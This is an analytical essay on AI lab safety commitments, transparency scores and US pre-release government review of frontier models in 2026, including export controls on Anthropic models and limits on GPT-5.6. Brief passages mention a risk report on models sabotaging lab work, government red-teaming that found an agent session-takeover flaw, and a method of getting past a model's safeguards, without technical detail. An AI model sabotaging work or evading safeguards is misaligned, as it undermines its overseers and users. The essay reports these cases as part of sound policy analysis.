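The leading labs now publish more, partly because state laws have begun to require it. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to match legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company also promises to publish its findings on severe risks with each frontier release, though it still has some discretion over which releases count as frontier. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card in November.

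Anthropic goes furthest in voluntary disclosure, publishing risk reports every three to six months that cover the combined risk from its models. The August *Risk Report* (2026) spends about sixty pages on the danger that a model might sabotage important work, especially inside Anthropic. It covers the weak points of the company's argument and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

The other three labs disclose less, judging by the evidence the Future of Life Institute gathered up to June 2026. Its reviewers found Google DeepMind's model cards slightly less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had added internal and outside tests but left out tests for manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, including a lack of data on how well its models can do AI research. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began.

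### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A lab that keeps the commitments in its safety framework could lose its position to rivals that have promised less. The three leading labs have all responded by making some of their commitments conditional.

In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

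OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
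- It must keep its own safeguards "more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and also of OpenAI's decision to make tests for political disinformation optional.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four, because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made it. The last is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, nearly any safeguards would be more protective.

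The third condition depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second, so a lab that relaxes its own barriers may add little risk. But each model that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, however many reckless rivals there are. OpenAI's executives would make the judgement themselves. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

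Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the 2026 revision the most significant so far. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

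The policy now has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference between them gives some idea of what Anthropic thinks it cannot promise alone.

Anthropic promises that its models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon will have protections at least as strong as its present ones, applied to more uses. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded group would be unlikely to break through the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require security at around the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a think tank. That level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

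Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has made some commitments to follow its stricter recommendations, but they apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

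This is close to the position of a player in the race game who would play Safe if the rival did. The position is coherent, but Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before keeping it had caused the company to lose a race. The version that applied in April did keep one check, requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, to approve a decision to go ahead if a comparison with competitors played a major part in it.

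Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The April 2026 version recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, up to RAND's fourth level for models that could automate AI research. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that the company had effectively voided the promises to pause made in earlier versions.

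Meta has also weakened its pause commitments, according to the institute. Reviewers warned that if every lab may relax when another does, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

Labs have loosened the wording of their safety frameworks, but they have not always loosened their practice. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework because its models were approaching the framework's highest danger levels, and it tightened its safeguards in the meantime. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

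### Scoring what the labs disclose

Three studies compare companies' disclosures systematically. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public about their data, models and effects on users. The latest edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last, at 14.

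The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of them poorly. Without those four, the average is about 50. But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to prepare a report on their own transparency, compared with 74% the year before. The stricter criteria don't explain that drop, although some companies may have declined because they expected to score badly.

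The Future of Life Institute's index focuses more on safety. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose how to weight the indicators. The table shows the results for the five American frontier labs, and its last column shows the change in their transparency scores.

| Company | Safety index, winter 2025 | Safety index, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Safety framework | Transparency index, 2024 to 2025 |
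|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- | down less than 10 points |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | down 14 points |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | B- | C | down less than 10 points |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | down 29 points |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | D | new, 14 points |

OpenAI's score is so close to the border between C and C+ that the institute prints both grades. The overall grades also cover topics such as military contracts and harm to children, so the information-sharing column is a better measure of disclosure. But that column also partly measures agreement with the institute, since its indicators include returning the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

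In the third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments they made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting the files that contain their models, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

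A zero means that a company had disclosed nothing publicly, and a company with excellent security might well prefer to keep the details private. The study also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether competition made things worse. xAI had not signed the commitments.

The scores suggest that public disclosure got somewhat worse in 2025 and that companies differ widely. Meta and xAI are both behind in the race, but xAI slipped in the safety index while Meta improved. A company's management therefore seems to affect disclosure at least as much as its place in the race does.

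### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the press. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

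The mechanism is plausible, since the labs compete for the same few researchers. But Amodei tells the story without naming a practice or a company that copied it, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals.

Safety frameworks are the best documented case of a practice that rivalry may have encouraged. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Meta and xAI now have frameworks too. Anthropic says it had hoped other labs would adopt frameworks, but that only parts of its plan worked out.

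But governments were also pushing labs to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit the following May. Anthropic gave the others a model to copy, but it is unclear how many would have copied it without the summits.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, are another possible example. Google DeepMind's framework already called for them at its highest danger levels when OpenAI took up the idea for training in September 2026. But OpenAI traces the idea to industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and it acted after the Hugging Face break-in.

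Labs can copy each other's weaker safety commitments as easily as stronger ones. OpenAI's competitor clause came six months after Anthropic's footnote. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in 2026, Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make one if Anthropic could not. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the change had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

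The other labs' safety grades are not consistently catching up with Anthropic's, which suggests that the race to the top is not strong. Between the last two safety indices, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's slipped, Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and xAI's fell to an F. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, ranked in the middle for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that big companies try to avoid ranking very low but have little to gain from ranking very high. If so, reputation would explain why nearly every lab has a safety framework but few have strict ones.

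There is better evidence that pressure from customers encourages disclosure. Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to other businesses are far more open than the rest, and earned about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models. IBM is one of these companies, and its corporate buyers have lawyers who ask where the training data came from. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model. Anthropic is, and its score fell in 2025, when it left the researchers to compile its transparency report.

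## How government review before release works

Rivalry among the labs helped create the federal review system, which later shrank partly because of fear of foreign rivals. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a note on Mondaq, a legal briefing site, such models changed the mind of an administration that had consistently resisted anything likely to slow the industry.

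### From 90 days to 30

The White House planned a signing ceremony on 21 May for an executive order on AI. The draft order gave the government a formal role in evaluating models, with a review window of up to 90 days, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing for developers, notes that technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony. Trump called off the ceremony because he feared that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

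AI companies had argued that compulsory testing would slow them down while their Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. The Next Web reports that the draft would have made testing compulsory, but this is less certain. Officials had a new seven-page draft by 24 May, and Trump signed the final order in private on 2 June. By then the window was 30 days and participation was voluntary.

A model could lose its lead during a 90-day review. But a review window that applied to every American lab would have delayed them all equally, so the concern makes most sense if it is about falling behind China.

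### What the order provides

The third section of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review process in consultation with the White House and NIST.

Officials had to develop a classified way of measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold above which a model is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn why its model qualified.

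Only a model's hacking ability determines whether it is covered. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with the labs.

A lab can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the lab can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as an exclusive preview for the US government.

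The order's 30 days run up to the date a lab gives a model to a selected group of outside users, rather than to general release. The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but many summaries, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrongly count back from general release. If a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks and security firms on 1 October and to everyone on 15 November, officials could have it from 1 September, 75 days before the public. Counting back from general release would give officials the model on 16 October, two weeks after the banks started using it.

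Thirty days is also a maximum, so a lab could offer three and still comply with the order. The lab sets the planned release date, and nothing in the section lets officials change it, whatever they find. The section also doesn't cover two situations that matter when labs are competing. If a lab skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to everyone, the 30 days have no starting point. And the window never applies to a model that a lab keeps for its own use.

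The lab and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. A lab may prefer to give early access to its biggest customers, so it may not always agree with the government on which partners to choose.

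Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section authorises the government to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This protects the labs less than it seems to, because the order leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic that same month. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab could not sue the government merely for violating it.

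According to the Congressional Research Service, the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The order also relies on money agencies already have.

### What the testers do with a model

Most public knowledge of the testing comes from CAISI's work, since the NSA's part is classified. Labs often give CAISI a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, so that testers can measure the model's abilities directly. A released model will usually refuse to write code for breaking into a bank, which hides whether it could write the code. If it could, someone who later found a way around the safeguards could use that ability. Testers can also attack the ordinary version to find out how well its safeguards work.

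In December 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published a joint report on OpenAI's o1 that gives an example of such a measurement. The American testers gave the model 40 publicly available hacking exercises. It solved 45% of them, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. The difference indicates how much the new model adds to what is already on the market. The report also covered biology and software development.

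CAISI's 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government specialists can check a model's answers against secret knowledge, such as details of weapons or unpublished software flaws. But the lab may hear a conclusion without seeing the evidence, because few of its employees have security clearances.

In return for giving the government access to their models, labs learn about weaknesses they can fix before attackers find them. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask probing questions about how a model works, what data it was trained on and how it performed in simulated attacks. This creates some risk for the labs, because government computers holding answers from several of them would be an attractive target for spies.

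In September 2025, OpenAI described one of the clearest successes. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. It then attacked the released version and found a combination of weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

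This is good evidence that government testers can find problems a well-funded lab has missed. But they found this one after the launch, so the case doesn't show that review before release works. It was also an ordinary security problem with an ordinary fix. If testers instead found that a model was good at hacking, the lab couldn't remove that ability in a day and would have to choose between stronger safeguards, fewer users and a later release.

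The public knows about the case because OpenAI chose to publish it. Days after Trump signed the 2026 order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it had assessed (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

### The framework that nobody outside may read

The order called for a framework setting out how labs and officials would work together. The framework is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. Even these details became public only through a lawsuit. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, takes them from an index that the government had to provide.

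A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were largely absent.

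Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details. It said the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider leaks.

The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it covers certain models whose code is not public. The order's timetable suggests that officials will mostly see models when they are nearly ready for release, not while the lab is still deciding how to train them.

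Leaving out open models would be an odd choice on safety grounds, since developers can't withdraw them after release. Officials may have had reasons for it, but Axios' sources said only that open models came up at the briefing and did not elaborate.

Neither the government nor the lab has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News. If a lab releases a model without mentioning a review, outsiders can't tell whether officials approved of it, objected to it or never saw it. Some labs volunteer the information, as Google did on 21 July when it said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

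### The lawsuit and the reasons for secrecy

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in those pages beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

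The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government nevertheless refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms. In a letter of 30 October, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and gave several reasons:

- Disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
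- A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats protects some of the material.
- The lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists.
- Advice to the president, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice are confidential.

The index of withheld records lists 28 messages to AI labs, all but one of them emails, that identify trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The underlying customer lists had been sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The joint selection described in the order therefore seems to work, at least in part, by labs proposing customers and officials clearing them. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing customers five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so.

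Some of the government's reasons for keeping review details confidential are good. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the agencies most. A list of customers with early access would be valuable to a lab's competitors. Labs would also tell officials less if they expected rivals to read what they disclosed.

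These reasons apply to test methods, results and customers' names. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or a lab's options if it disagrees. The essay *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that officials must hide anything that would help an attacker, but argues for narrow restrictions. It adds that secrecy damages trust, because people may suspect favouritism when officials clear a model and a political grudge when they object to one.

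Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy makes corruption more likely, as well as mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

The text setting out the rules for the government's checks on the labs was still secret in early December, but the administration did announce deadlines for the separate accord on self-policing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced them after officials met the companies that had signed the accord on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later.

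### Five questions for a fair review

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that the government can reasonably review powerful models before release, but she is concerned about whether officials follow a procedure or simply use their discretion. She proposes five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The table compares what the public knows with what she wants.

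| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Public categories of capability and a public standard of evidence |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days, with no rules for starting, extending or ending it | A fixed limit, then release unless officials invoke a legal power |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations in August, with no published criteria | Public criteria and a clear account of who decides |
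| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | The order contains no appeal procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to a different authority |
| What will the public learn? | Neither side has to publish anything | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

The government has done something similar with its export rules, which have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while its methods of assessment stayed classified. A company could work out whether the rules applied to it without learning any secrets.

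AI has no equally good number. Earlier proposals used the amount of computation that goes into training a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union. A developer knows this figure in advance, but a little further training can make a model much more dangerous without taking it over the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and combine it with tests of what each model can do. She wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether their models will face review.

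De Mooy's most debatable proposal is to allow release by default when the review period ends. If testers noticed something alarming on day 29 and needed two more weeks, they would need a law that lets them stop the release, and the order doesn't provide one. A lab in a hurry could also answer questions slowly until the period ended. Without a deadline, though, officials can extend a voluntary 30-day review indefinitely without having to justify the delay. De Mooy cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which went to a limited group for two weeks before its wider release, as a case in which nobody had defined when the review period started or what would happen when it ended.

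Publishing yearly statistics would carry much less risk. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and its outcome. Congress could use the same figures to see whether officials treat competing labs alike.

### American testers before British ones

In 2024 the American and British institutes tested new models together and published joint reports on o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By September 2026, the White House wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to wait until the US government had reviewed new models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the request to OpenAI and Anthropic came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared new models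 with American partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

This explanation is somewhat persuasive. If a model can find unknown flaws in government software, officials have good reason to fix them before more people can use the model. The explanation also fits the order, which gives the US government access before any other trusted partner. In August, Axios had reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner.

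A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The news broke while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the British institute in global AI safety. His government played down the damage and said it was still working closely with Washington and the labs.

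It is unclear how far the request explains Anthropic's decision to exclude the institute from testing Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had launched three weeks before the report. ITPro reports that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials had already described the exclusion to the Financial Times as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. But according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible. American officials evidently had some say in when foreign partners could use the model.

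The British tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra don't contradict the official's account of the policy, since American testers may have seen the model earlier.

The order of testing need not make anyone less safe if a lab waits for both governments before it releases a model, since the British would only test it a few weeks later. But a lab under pressure from its competitors has little reason to wait for a second government once the first has finished. The model then reaches the public without a check by the British institute, the better-funded of the two. British testers can still buy access to a released model, but they need the lab's help to study a version without safeguards.

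The secret framework might settle whether labs may share models with foreign governments during an American review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that this was still unsettled in mid-October.

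## How a voluntary review came to bind the labs

A government request with no legal force can still bind a lab if officials could use other powers against it for refusing, and refusing would hurt it more than complying. Suppose that complying delays a model by 14 days, while refusing carries a one-in-four chance of an order that takes the model off the market for 60 days. The lab would lose 15 days on average by refusing, so it does slightly better to comply. The threat works even if a court would eventually strike down the order, as long as the order would last long enough to hurt the lab.

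Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, nearly described this mechanism to Congress in July 2026. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government had the authority to compel the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Executive Order 14409, according to S&P Global (2026). Companies had learned this from the department's action against Anthropic in June.

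### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a few days before the government acted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed.

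In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test its safeguards by attacking them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said that no tester had found a universal method of defeating the safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, a few days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, PBS reported. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that officials first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The administration says Anthropic did not take the warning seriously.

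At 5:21 pm that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis.

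The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell who they were. Many live in the United States, and some work for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig points out that checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. Other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's models automatically, and a foreign employee may be behind any of those requests. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening but left its older models available.

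Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export law to take Fable 5 away from Americans too. The official who spoke to Axios said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which gives this argument some support. But officials who only wanted to keep the model from foreign hackers might have said the same.

Anthropic obeyed but called the order disproportionate. It argued that every company's safeguards have gaps, so the same standard would stop all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Kessler later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said assessing the risk was CAISI's job.

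Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) calls a significant new application of export controls.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that every approved organisation was American, so people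 defending networks in allied countries still had no access.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Some previous users of Mythos 5 did not regain access. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access, although a licence was no longer required.

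Anthropic had made concessions to get this far. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick also listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised officials access to its frontier models before release, quick reports on ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

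Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Pre-release review is voluntary under Trump's executive order, but Anthropic could now lose the right to serve foreign customers if it skips one. The exact terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a single missed review would count as a breach.

### Thirteen days of limits on GPT-5.6

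OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch. Altman discussed the model at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company did not expect severe restrictions.

On 24 June, Altman told employees that the model would go to a small group first at the government's request. In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traces the request to two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that advises the president on science and technology. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

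Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that companies were unsure who was in charge because the order against Anthropic had come from the Commerce Department. Gold's source also said that OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

OpenAI's limited launch on 26 June gave about 20 companies access. Hours later, Anthropic announced the partial return of Mythos 5 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The newest models from both companies were now available only to customers the government had accepted.

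OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company "shared" its partners' participation with the government. This could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and only told officials who they were, but Altman's memo suggests that officials had the final say. The index of records withheld in Protect Democracy's lawsuit supports the memo. It lists messages to labs, starting on 25 June, about partners whom officials had cleared.

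OpenAI complied but objected in public. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers, network defenders and foreign partners. Altman announced the limited launch on social media as "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning to open the model to everyone. Still, the company considered compliance the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

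CAISI continued testing the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given its approval (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model on 9 July, and Quartz (2026) reported that the general rollout began that day.

General release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days after its limited launch. The executive order's 30-day review period ends when a lab gives the model to its trusted partners. The limits on GPT-5.6 began at that point, so the 13-day delay fell outside the review period. Including the month of previews, OpenAI dealt with officials over the model for about six weeks.

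The 13-day delay probably hurt OpenAI less than a delay that long usually would, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days. For the other eight, Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to anyone while OpenAI's best model was still restricted.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation?

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, argued when Trump signed the executive order that it really created a licensing system. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, he wrote that events had proved him right. His main complaint is that nobody knows what safety standards a lab must meet to get approval, and he thinks that includes the administration.

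Adam Conner makes the fullest version of the argument in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that officials now decide what standards the strongest models must meet, who can use them early and when the public gets them. He regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. Conner's think tank is on the left, but some on the right use the phrase too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, spoke of a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

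Conner thinks the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

The White House rejects the description. In its best-known reply, reported by CNBC on 17 July and reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an unnamed official said the White House does not approve releases. The official added that labs are free to decline tests and meetings, and that companies alone decide the "timing and scope of releases". Nine days earlier, an official had used almost the same words to deny to Axios that OpenAI had received a green light, adding, "No such permission is required or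 granted". Officials appear to be using a prepared line.

CNBC's other sources contradicted the official about who decides a release's scope, which includes the choice of partners. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was taking over the choice of who gets the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen early users through its Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. One source expected future rollouts to need explicit government approval for each partner. Another said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of these decisions.

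The two cases have some features of a licence and lack others:

| Feature of a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The company needs approval before release | No, the licence requirement came days after the launch | Not by law, but OpenAI held back general release while officials tested the model |
| The company knows the criteria | No | No |
| Acting without approval brings a penalty | Yes, from 12 June | None that officials stated |
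| Approval protects the company later | No, Lutnick can impose the controls again | Officials gave no known guarantee |
| The company can appeal | Lutnick's letter of 30 June set out no procedure | No known procedure |

The White House official's statement fairly describes Fable 5's launch, which came before any licence requirement, but it is wrong about the 18 days that followed. Lutnick required a licence, and the government decided who could use Mythos 5 and when. The order came from the Commerce Department, but PBS reported that the president had agreed with the concern behind it, so the department was hardly acting alone.

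The licensing argument doesn't quite fit Anthropic's case either. A company with a licence normally knows it may sell its product. Anthropic had let government testers attack Fable 5 for weeks and still lost the model days after its launch. The government acted more like a regulator recalling a product, though without published standards for when a recall is justified.

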